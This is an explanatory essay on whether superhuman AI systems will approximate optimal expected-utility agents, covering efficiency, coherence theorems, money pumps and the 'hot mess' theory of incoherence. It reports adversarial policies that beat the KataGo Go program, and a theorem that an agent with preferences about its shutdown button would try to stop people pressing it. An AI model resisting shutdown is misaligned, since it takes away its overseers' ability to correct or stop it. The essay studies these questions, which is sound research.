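# Whether superhuman AI systems will approximate optimal agents

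## What superhuman, efficient and optimal mean

An optimal agent is an idealized decision-maker that always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its information, with no limit on how much it can compute. Economists and philosophers use the idea as a standard of rational choice. Writers on AI safety also use it for prediction, often treating a very capable AI system as an optimal agent and asking which action would best serve its goals. People disagree about how close real systems, including ones far better than humans, will come to this ideal, partly because they conflate different standards of performance.

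Checkers and Go programs illustrate the difference between optimal and superhuman play. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives a computer proof that neither side can force a win, along with a strategy that never loses from the starting position with either colour. KataGo, a Go program, plays far above the best professionals but has no such guarantee. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs beat that opponent. KataGo's developer then added positions from this kind of attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a further attack that still won more than half its games, using board shapes that people handle easily.

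KataGo and the checkers program are both superhuman, meaning reliably better than the best people at the task. Yet an amateur watching KataGo play could have improved some of its moves, while nobody could improve the checkers program's result against a perfect opponent.

### The optimal agent

Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to the agent, weighted by its probability and summed. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

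EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and the walker values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with the umbrella at 8, a wet walk with the umbrella at 6 and a wet walk without it at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0. Bringing it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, so an optimal agent brings it. If the chance of rain were below 25%, an optimal agent would leave it at home.

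If the day stays dry, the agent didn't need the umbrella, but carrying it was still not a mistake, because whether a choice is optimal depends on the information available at the time. It also depends on the agent's own values, so an agent with strange or harmful goals can be optimal.

Calculating the best choice takes seconds when there are two options and one uncertain event. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and Go has roughly 10¹⁷², which makes optimal play in Go infeasible to compute, as Wang and colleagues point out. Even in a solved game, perfect play and optimal play can differ. Perfect play means choosing, in every legal position, a move that preserves the best achievable result. An optimal agent that wanted to beat a fallible opponent would also pick, among the moves that guarantee at least a draw, the one most likely to provoke an error. The checkers proof provides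 neither, because it may not show how to win after the opponent blunders, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

The most general formal version of the optimal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler environments more weight, revises the weights as observations arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all those environments with those weights, though another agent may do better in a particular one. No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also proves that, for AIXI in its original form, no program's answers settle on AIXI's choices even with ever more running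 time. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and checking whether they do can take forever. If the definition of long-run value is also adjusted, a program can eventually settle on an action within a small margin of the best, but nobody can tell when it has done so. What counts as "simpler" depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI is therefore a theoretical upper limit, and no one can measure how far a given system falls short of it.

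### A scale of relative ability

On a single task, comparison with people is much easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, developed a scale for it on Arbital, a reference website with a large section on AI alignment. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* gives these levels and examples:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The program can do nothing its operators cannot do | Chess in 1966, against a master |
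| Infrahuman | The program is weaker but finds some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The program wins some games and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The program matches exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The program always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to the program's play | Chess around 2016 |
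| Strongly superhuman | The program is far ahead, or wins in ways that shock experts | Go in 2017, first signs |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Checkers in 2007 |

The date for efficient chess is the least certain. It rests on an impression that teams of a human and a computer had begun to lose to computers playing alone, and the page includes a request for a citation. Arbital's own entry on efficiency is more cautious, saying that a strong human might still find a better move than a chess program's. A grandmaster with hours to think might spot a modern program's mistake, but a casual player has no hope of doing so.

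The levels do not always come in this order. People learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly after a little practice, so a perfect program for it is optimal without being superhuman. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent* (2016), therefore defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman *or* at least optimal in every cognitive domain. He adds that a superintelligence desperate to win a physical game of noughts and crosses might sabotage the other player, since it could take actions in the real world besides marking the grid.

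A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, and this case matters more for AI. In a rich domain, a program may play well enough to shock experts and still have odd weak spots where a human can see that its move is wrong. The Arbital entry describes this combination as a possibility, and KataGo's losses are an actual example.

### Efficiency relative to people

A system is "efficient" relative to humans if it makes no mistake that people could systematically predict in advance. Mistakes that people identify only in hindsight or by a lucky guess don't count. This sense of the word is unrelated to saving energy, money or computation. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* divides efficiency into one part about beliefs and one about actions.

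Epistemic efficiency means that people cannot predict a directional bias in the system's estimates. For example, a superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun might be far off, but people should not be able to predict that it will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The system can use any reasoning that leads people to expect such an error, and correct its estimate. In statistical terms, the expected value of the error, given everything people know, is zero.

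A system is instrumentally efficient if its strategy achieves at least as much expected utility, by its own preferences, as the best strategy people can think of. The concept is mainly used to argue against predictions that an AI will follow a plan people can improve on. Suppose someone predicts that an AI built to make paperclips will follow plan X, and a listener thinks of a plan Y that would yield more paperclips. An efficient AI will probably not follow X. If it does, Y had a hidden flaw or X was better than it looked. The AI may not choose Y either, because there may be a better plan that no person has thought of.

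Both definitions need a domain and a comparison group. They also require the system to be able to consider a wide enough range of hypotheses and plans, because people could sometimes correct it if they could think of one that it could not. The definitions do not settle whether great cognitive power brings efficiency.

The stock market is the closest everyday model of an efficient agent. Someone who claims they can repeatedly use public information to predict 10% moves in large companies' share prices a month ahead is almost certainly wrong. Prices can still be badly mistaken, and they sometimes correct sharply, but outsiders cannot reliably predict the direction or timing. Arbital proposes treating an efficient agent's estimates with at least as much respect as a believer in efficient markets gives to General Motors' share price.

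The analogy covers only beliefs, and only those about heavily traded assets over short periods. A market price is an estimate and does not select a plan. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would design a nuclear plant at least as good as any design already proposed. A chess program facing an ordinary player is a better model for actions. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts an engine from 1985, which might have a visible tendency to move its queen more than winning required, with one from 2015, whose moves an unaided amateur can explain only by their tendency to win.

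The metaphor in that entry's title describes a machine more powerful than an efficient agent has to be. The machine looks into the future of every possible output and emits whichever one leads to the most paperclips. If that output were the key to a 4096-bit cipher, the machine would produce it at once. An efficient agent does not need this ability, because it only has to do at least as well as people can advise, and people cannot guess the key.

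Some writers describe corporations as existing superintelligences, which makes them a useful test of the definition. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that they are strongly superhuman at work that many people can divide among themselves. Boeing, for example, designs a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. The advantage mostly disappears when the work can't be divided. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have entered its best Go player in a match against the world champion and would probably still have lost.

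Corporations fail both halves of the efficiency test. Very few run internal prediction markets, and outsiders can often see a better way for a firm to pursue its apparent goals. A company's share price may be efficient even when the company is not. For example, the price may jump when the company fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that the appointment was a mistake but had no way to make money by correcting it.

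It is less clear how much follows from this verdict. A commenter on Arbital's efficiency entry objected that safety problems do not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, so corporations could still be a useful comparison. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* treats efficiency as sufficient but not necessary for a system to think of any tactic a person can.

### Three distances

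People arguing about advanced AI often confuse how far a system is from people, from the optimum, and from the best correction a person could offer. For a given task, let *h* be the expected result of the best people, *s* the system's, *o* the best possible, and *c* the best that people could reach by overruling the system wherever they could foresee a mistake. People could leave the system alone or ignore it entirely, so *c* is at least as high as both *s* and *h*, and cannot exceed *o*.

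A superhuman system has *s* > *h*, an instrumentally efficient one has *c* = *s*, and an optimal one has *s* = *o*. Every optimal system is therefore efficient, and every efficient system is at least as good as people. A superhuman system need not be efficient or optimal. Suppose the best people score 60 on a task where perfection is 100. A program that scores 90, and 95 with human corrections, is superhuman but not efficient, because people can foresee some of its mistakes. Another program that scores only 65 is efficient if nobody can find anything to correct, even though it is much further from the optimum.

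Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, chose among these distances when they defined artificial superintelligence. Their working definition compares the system with people and requires it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They also considered requiring the system alone to do virtually as well as the system together with a large group of people, which amounts to *c* = *s*. They judged this a higher bar, potentially quite a bit higher, and kept the first definition.

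Some of these distances are also easier to measure than others. A match against champions compares *s* with *h*. The value of *o* is rarely known outside solved games, and experts can misjudge it. Go masters thought they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play, then raised their estimate to three or four after playing DeepMind's program AlphaGo. The value of *c* changes with what people know. Wang's team needed a machine search to find KataGo's weakness, but human experts have since beaten KataGo with the same strategy and no computer help.

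There are four competing views on how these distances will change as AI improves. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong, general optimization removes every significant mistake people could foresee, even though perfect consistency would still take too much computation. The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* takes the opposing view that capable systems will stay inconsistent in their goals and choices, as humans and other animals are. Because thinking takes computation, others expect even very powerful systems to keep relying on heuristics, which are simple rules that usually give a good answer but don't guarantee one. The fourth view is that on many tasks, the best human performance is so close to the best possible that even an optimal agent would beat people only narrowly.

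## The view that strong optimization removes every mistake people can foresee

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital is about coherence, meaning consistency among an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices. He concludes that a powerful enough AI will look to people like an expected-utility maximizer. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimization, applied by its makers or by the system itself.
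2. Inconsistent beliefs and preferences lead to behaviour that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.
3. If an inconsistency is simple enough for people to predict, finding and removing it takes little computation.
4. People should therefore not expect to predict any significant inconsistency in such a system.

"Optimization" covers any process that searches for better-performing versions of a system, such as programmers fixing faults, training by trial and error, or a system rewriting its own code. The process doesn't have to aim at rationality, as long as programmers dislike seeing their AI waste money or training rewards the versions that waste less.

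### How inconsistency costs an agent something

Yudkowsky's first example, which he adapted from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay $50 for a taxi to a city it prefers. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 to reach San Francisco, another $50 to reach San Jose, and a third $50 to return to Berkeley. Each ride takes it to a city it prefers to the last, but it ends up where it started with $150 less, and it may then repeat the trip.

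Decision theorists say that staying in Berkeley "dominates" the round trip because it is better in one respect and worse in none. Calling the trip a loss assumes that the agent wants money consistently, even though its preferences about cities are inconsistent.

Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson counts a scheme as a money pump only if the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

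The second example, the Allais paradox, is an inconsistency about risk that many people share.

| Choice | Option A | Option B | Most people pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million | A |
| Second | 10% chance of $1 million | 9% chance of $5 million | B |

No utility function fits both picks. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero, and let *u*₁ and *u*₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Picking A in the first choice requires *u*₁ > 0.9*u*₅. Picking B in the second requires 0.09*u*₅ > 0.1*u*₁, or equivalently 0.9*u*₅ > *u*₁.

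Yudkowsky shows how this contradiction can cost the agent two cents. Two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99, and a switch sets which option of the second choice the agent gets. With the switch at A, the agent wins $1 million if the number is 90 to 99. With the switch at B, it wins $5 million if the number is 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a cent to move it to B.

The operator then rolls the die for the tens digit. If it shows anything but 9, the agent wins nothing in either position. If it shows 9, position A gives $1 million for certain and position B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. These are the options in the first choice, so the agent pays another cent to move the switch back to A. It has now spent two cents, and the switch is back where it started. If the tens digit isn't 9, the agent has still wasted the first cent, so it would have done better never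 to touch the switch, whatever the dice showed.

An agent that foresaw the second payment could refuse to make the first. It would avoid the loss, but only by going against its present preference for B.

### Why the agent only has to appear consistent

Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent, as Yudkowsky shows with an example from mathematics. By the rules of probability, two statements can't both be true with a higher probability than either has alone. Let one statement be an unproved theorem and the other a lemma, an intermediate result that would help to prove it. Asked about the theorem, an agent might give it a probability of 30%. Asked next about the theorem and the lemma together, it sees how a proof might go and answers 50%. (The percentages are invented.)

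An observer can point out that the agent rated the combination above one of its parts without receiving any new outside evidence. But the agent never held the two estimates at the same time, and after thinking about the lemma it would raise its estimate for the theorem too. To rule out such discrepancies, it would have to consider every lemma that might matter before giving any answer.

Yudkowsky sees two ways to save the claim. The first is that advanced agents might strictly obey some theory of rationality designed for reasoners with limited computation. He finds this plausible, but it leaves largely open what that theory would be. He therefore bases any practical conclusions on a weaker claim, that people won't be able to predict a specific large violation in advance. People may be sure that an AI mathematician will sometimes revise its estimates in this way, and they may recognize such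 a revision afterwards. But to predict a particular revision, they would have to find the lemma first, and the AI can also find any lemma that people can find with little effort.

This makes the claim relative to the observer, like the definition of efficiency. An AI could appear consistent to an unaided person but not to a team with a large computer.

### Whether powerful systems will have gone through enough optimization

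Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons for the first premise. The practical routes to a very capable system tend to involve strong and general optimization, so most systems that matter will already have gone through it. A system that became powerful in some other way would probably optimize itself afterwards. An exception would have to avoid both kinds of optimization, such as a system whose makers apply vast computing power to known algorithms and somehow stop it from modifying itself or creating other agents. Yudkowsky thinks self-optimization would be the harder of the two to prevent.

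Participants in later forum discussions reported that Yudkowsky gave this premise a probability of 75%. The surviving text doesn't confirm this. The entry opens with "The probability that" but contains no figure, and neither does the LessWrong copy, edited by Yudkowsky and alexei (2015). The number may have been a vote. Users could apparently attach probabilities to Arbital's claims, since the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) wrote under a different claim that he was surprised by how confident "the voters" were. If the report is accurate, Yudkowsky thought there was about a 25% chance that this premise, the first step of the argument, was false.

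It is also unclear which claim the 75% applies to. In a loose sense, the premise is almost certainly true, because nobody builds a powerful AI by accident. But the entry's counterexample also satisfies the premise in that sense, because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network, are already highly optimized for their tasks. The argument depends on optimization that reaches the situations where an inconsistency would show up and do harm. Training can miss some of these situations, as KataGo's did when it left blunders that amateurs could see.

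### Whether foreseeable inconsistencies are cheap to remove

For probabilities, there is a cheap test. A set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets on which the agent loses whatever happens. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes scoring language models by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

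L(*p*) = max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes of Σ *b*ᵢ × (*E*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *E*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, and a bettor stakes half a unit against each. Whether or not it rains, the bettor loses 0.2 on one bet and gains 0.3 on the other, so the model's score is 0.1, while a consistent model would score zero.

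The test needs no correct answers or human labels, so developers could use the score as a penalty in training. The computation it requires grows only moderately with the number of events and distinguishable outcomes, but the number of outcomes can double with every event added. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions produce more than a million outcomes. This fits Yudkowsky's claim quite well, since checking the small sets of beliefs that a person might examine takes little computation, while checking everything an agent believes at once takes a very large amount.

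Training can also reduce inconsistency without targeting it. Andrews cites work in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model's related forecasts became harder to exploit with combinations of bets.

Removing an inconsistency from an AI's preferences may still not be worth the effort. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that an exploitable preference does no harm unless somebody exploits it, which requires knowing about the preference and having the right goods to trade. Consistent agents also remain open to fraud, threats and better-informed traders, so developers might protect an AI more by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences consistent.

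Bales's point is strongest for elaborate schemes like the Allais switch, which needs someone to operate it, and weaker for the circular traveller, who needs only a taxi service.

Bales also observes that successful organizations tolerate inconsistency. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies vote this way despite strong competitive pressure, presumably because the cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other benefits. This is weak evidence against the argument, since companies also keep making many other mistakes that outsiders can see.

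One of Bales's objections concerns systems that improve themselves. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can design a consistent successor only by changing one of these preferences. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which by the original's preferences means paying to be worse off. An inconsistent AI could therefore have a reason to leave its inconsistency in place, though human developers who noticed the cycle would not.

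### A proof by contradiction

A reader's comment under Arbital's entry on efficiency reaches a similar conclusion more directly. It assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows it has, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, so it would know about a bias it had not corrected. This contradicts the first assumption, so people can't predict any of its errors.

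An agent can know about a bias without correcting it. A person may know that they always underestimate how long a job will take and go on doing it. In an AI, the part that makes a choice may not have access to what another part has learned, or correcting the error may take more resources than it saves. The assumption that a known bias will be corrected is most plausible for a system that can inspect its own estimates and adjust them with little effort, as a forecaster can by moving a number up or down.

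The assumption about self-prediction holds by definition only for a system that is better than people at every cognitive task. Superhuman skill in one field doesn't guarantee it. Even for a system that meets the full definition, the proof has a gap, because being better overall at predicting errors doesn't mean predicting every error that people can. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and foresees 90 of them, while people foresee only 20. The system is far better at predicting its errors, but if 5 of those 20 are among the 10 it misses, people can still correct it. The proof works only if the system can foresee every error that people can, which is close to the proof's conclusion.

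### Exceptions that Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky lists several ways his own argument could fail. One is that some inconsistencies may do the agent no harm, so removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computation. People might predict these inconsistencies but could not use them to make the agent waste anything or get an outcome it likes less. The board's voting cycles might be of this kind if nobody ever brings the three plans to a vote in the wrong order.

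A system might also stay predictably inconsistent if it were built by brute force, running fixed algorithms with huge computing power, and could not modify itself. Yudkowsky thinks such a design might be possible but difficult if safety ever required it, because the developers would have to resist both the pressures that produced the system and any pressure it applied to itself. A training method might also overlook one form of inconsistency, but that inconsistency would last only if the system's self-improvement left it in place too.

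There might be a better method than probability theory and expected utility. Humans haven't studied the subject long enough to rule this out, and an advanced agent can only approximate the known theories. Yudkowsky replies that this wouldn't let people predict specific mistakes. They would have to know what the better method was, and that method would have to lead to something like driving in circles between three cities. He nonetheless advises developers not to let an AI's safety depend on its becoming coherent, unless they have other safeguards.

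### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky supports the premise that inconsistency harms an agent by citing mathematical results called coherence theorems. In his account, they show that an agent will behave self-destructively unless it acts on consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no such theorem exists.

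The most famous of the results Thornley examines is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
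- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem is not about losing money. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated policies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

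Thornley doubts the completeness condition most. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

Thornley proposes that an agent with a gap can avoid money pumps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without this policy, an agent with the egg and a dollar may trade both for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. An agent that follows the policy refuses the second trade, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar it gave up. Refusing goes against none of its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. The policy blocks every money pump for completeness, provided that the agent's strict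 preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps either.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered with a small theorem showing that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and no sequence of swaps can drain its money, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that avoiding cycles is a weaker condition than the transitivity that expected utility requires. Shah also conceded that his set-up assumes completeness. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether omitting completeness from informal summaries was a serious error. Shah thinks anyone arguing that AI is dangerous needs separate reasons to expect it to have goals.

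Another reply is that an agent following Thornley's policy behaves much like an expected-utility maximizer. Once it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as if the album were worth at least as much as the two together, and each further choice fills in another gap in its preferences. Its behavior differs only slightly from a maximizer's if it has one gap, but could differ considerably if it has many.

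Thornley's objection weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion less than its title suggests. An agent that follows the policy doesn't maximize expected utility, but it doesn't foreseeably waste money either. The objection refutes only the further inference that an agent maximizes expected utility if people can't foresee its mistakes.

That step affects predictions about whether an AI would let people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later theorem of Thornley's about an agent with a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to get the button pressed. The theorem does not apply to an agent with a preferential gap between the two, so Thornley has proposed training AI systems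 to have such gaps.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. If that is true of preferential gaps, competing developers have a reason to remove them even though no money pump forces them to. Ordinary training data may also discourage these gaps, because people who compare answers for AI training usually have to pick one and can't reply that the two are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes this practice and notes that it can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

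### What counts as the same outcome

All these arguments are hard to apply to real behaviour because someone has to decide which outcomes count as the same. The taxi example treats Berkeley after the trip as the same outcome as Berkeley before it, but an agent that enjoys round trips has made no mistake in spending its $150. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may value a banana most at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, in which case its preferences aren't circular. If preferences can depend on the time or on the whole course of events, every possible sequence of actions maximizes some utility function. Knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility would then not help people predict what it will do.

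One remedy is to allow only preferences about the state of the world at a given moment. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a model in which the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. But this excludes reasonable goals. A writer may want at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand, and no single moment contains enough information to tell whether that has happened. A real agent also never returns to exactly the same state, because after the taxi rides it is a little older and remembers the journey.

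A better remedy is to ignore differences that no optimization process would select for. No programmer or training method is likely to reward an AI for twitching in one particular random pattern, so there is little reason to think a twitching AI has that goal. This makes the prediction of coherence meaningful again, but the prediction then depends on what developers want and what training rewards, as well as on mathematics. Yudkowsky's argument already relies partly on such facts, for example when he assumes that programmers don't want their AI to pay for circular taxi rides.

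Some writers predict only that systems will move toward optimal agency, not how close they will get. AI Impacts' *Agency* suggests that anything with preferences is probably under pressure to become more coherent, and so more goal-directed. Bales expects AI systems to come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, though not necessarily very close, especially in situations they meet often or where others could exploit them.

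## The view that capable systems stay inconsistent

Some researchers reject even the modest forecast that AI systems will move toward optimal agency. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He calls an agent coherent to the extent that its behaviour serves one stable set of goals. This is broader than the consistency of preferences in the taxi and Allais examples, because an agent can avoid every money pump and still pursue unrelated projects.

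His main example is humans, who are apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth. Yet their goals change and conflict, and they often sabotage their own plans. Language models gave him a second reason for doubt. When a model does something unexpected, its behavior tends to depend on small details, such as the wording of the request or the random numbers used to generate the answer. It is almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

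### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He shuffled the starting order for each person and didn't tell them his hypothesis.

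People judging intelligence were told to consider an entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity uses it. People judging coherence were asked one question phrased in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

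On average, entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. This was true among living creatures (animals and people together), among organizations and among machine-learning models. But at the same rated intelligence, machine-learning models ranked far below living creatures in coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, because greater intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce. This partly supports the opposing view, since if selection made animals more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence, stronger selection might make AI more coherent too. He adds that evolution doesn't reliably favour coherence. A peacock's tail, for example, helps one male outcompete another but makes the species less fit.

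*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls its survey a pilot and its results suggestive. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that only two of the five raters ranked the language model GPT-3 as more intelligent than an oak tree. The same commenter saw little sign of a link between intelligence and incoherence among the humans alone. The volunteer who listed people was uncomfortable naming anyone widely seen as stupid, so the list ran only from average intelligence upward, and that narrow range could have hidden a correlation.

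### What the raters may have measured

Simple things are easy to describe as pursuing a goal. A ball rolling downhill, for instance, minimizes its potential energy. Another participant in the forum discussion imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water. A thirsty oak won't pull the lever, but raters may still find it more coherent than a rat because a simpler model describes most of what the oak does. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises the possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones and only look more disorderly because people understand fewer of a crow's actions. A superintelligence with complicated goals could look disorderly for the same reason.

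The result for organizations may also reflect how the list was compiled. Volunteers asked to name institutions will think of well-known ones. An institution can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and people rarely think of one that is neither. The less clever institutions on the list will therefore tend to be single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated among institutions in general.

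A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) observed that the three versions of the coherence question are about different things. A single utility function and a consistent set of goals both suggest an agent that wants one specific thing. Self-undermining behaviour describes someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment without changing their approach. An agent with many unrelated goals could pursue all of them efficiently, and would then seem incoherent by the first two versions and coherent by the third. Only self-undermining leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, so only the third version bears directly on Yudkowsky's argument.

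Another commenter there thinks the raters noticed something real. Google is more capable than it was with fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably fit together less well. Someone who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve more problems than before, but connects the theorems poorly to the rest of what they know. In both examples, new parts add capability faster than anyone integrates them. This seems a better reason than the survey to expect disorder in capable AI, since developers also keep adding skills to their models.

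Incoherence may not limit a system much, though. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In a hypothetical example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while a less coherent agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it has an effective capability of 30.

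A long comment in the 2023 discussion argued that an agent can be powerful without being very coherent. An amoeba may well be more coherent than a human, but people kill amoebas in vast numbers with soap and bleach, usually without noticing. The US Congress is not very coherent either, yet it passes laws that bind both Sohl-Dickstein and the commenter. Another participant argued that developers in effect select for intelligence multiplied by coherence, because they want systems that get things done. Very incoherent systems would then lose out in training or in the market.

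Sohl-Dickstein also concedes that the pattern might reverse at some level of intelligence, if an agent became able to examine its own behaviour and make it more coherent. A survey of existing animals, people, institutions and AI models can't rule out such a reversal. He would treat intelligence and coherence rising together as a warning sign.

### Language models as dynamical systems

Sohl-Dickstein has a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the survey. Acting only to pursue one goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-authored, develops this argument for language models.

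A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A language model is a dynamical system because each word it writes changes its state, so a whole answer traces a path through the space of possible states. An optimizer is a system whose paths make progress toward a goal. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model an optimizer. Developers have to train it to act as one and to pursue the goals they intend.

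Systems that optimize a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, according to the paper, meaning they make up a vanishingly small share, like the points on a single line within a square. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues write that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the space. As a rough illustration, halving every dimension divides a 10-dimensional space into 1,024 regions and a 20-dimensional space into more than a million, and a steady optimizer has to move the right way in all of them. Random deviations also tend to accumulate along a path unless something corrects them, and a system acting in the real world often can't undo a step.

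Sohl-Dickstein gives two reasons why training may not make systems consistent, even though it usually has a well-defined objective. First, people use trained models in settings where the objective no longer applies. Second, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the objective is usually not fixed during training, because common methods learn from outdated data and from several models that change together.

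RobertM's post answers the measure-zero claim with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are also a vanishingly small share of all dynamical systems, yet language models do both. The share would matter if developers picked systems at random, but they deliberately train them to behave usefully. RobertM adds that the leading AI companies are working hard to build systems that can reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods.

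Sohl-Dickstein agreed that nearly every useful property is equally rare and said this was his point, because developers have to work hard to achieve each one. He also expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of whatever they were trained to achieve. But he thinks developers work to reduce total error and make no meaningful effort to control whether the remaining errors are consistent or random.

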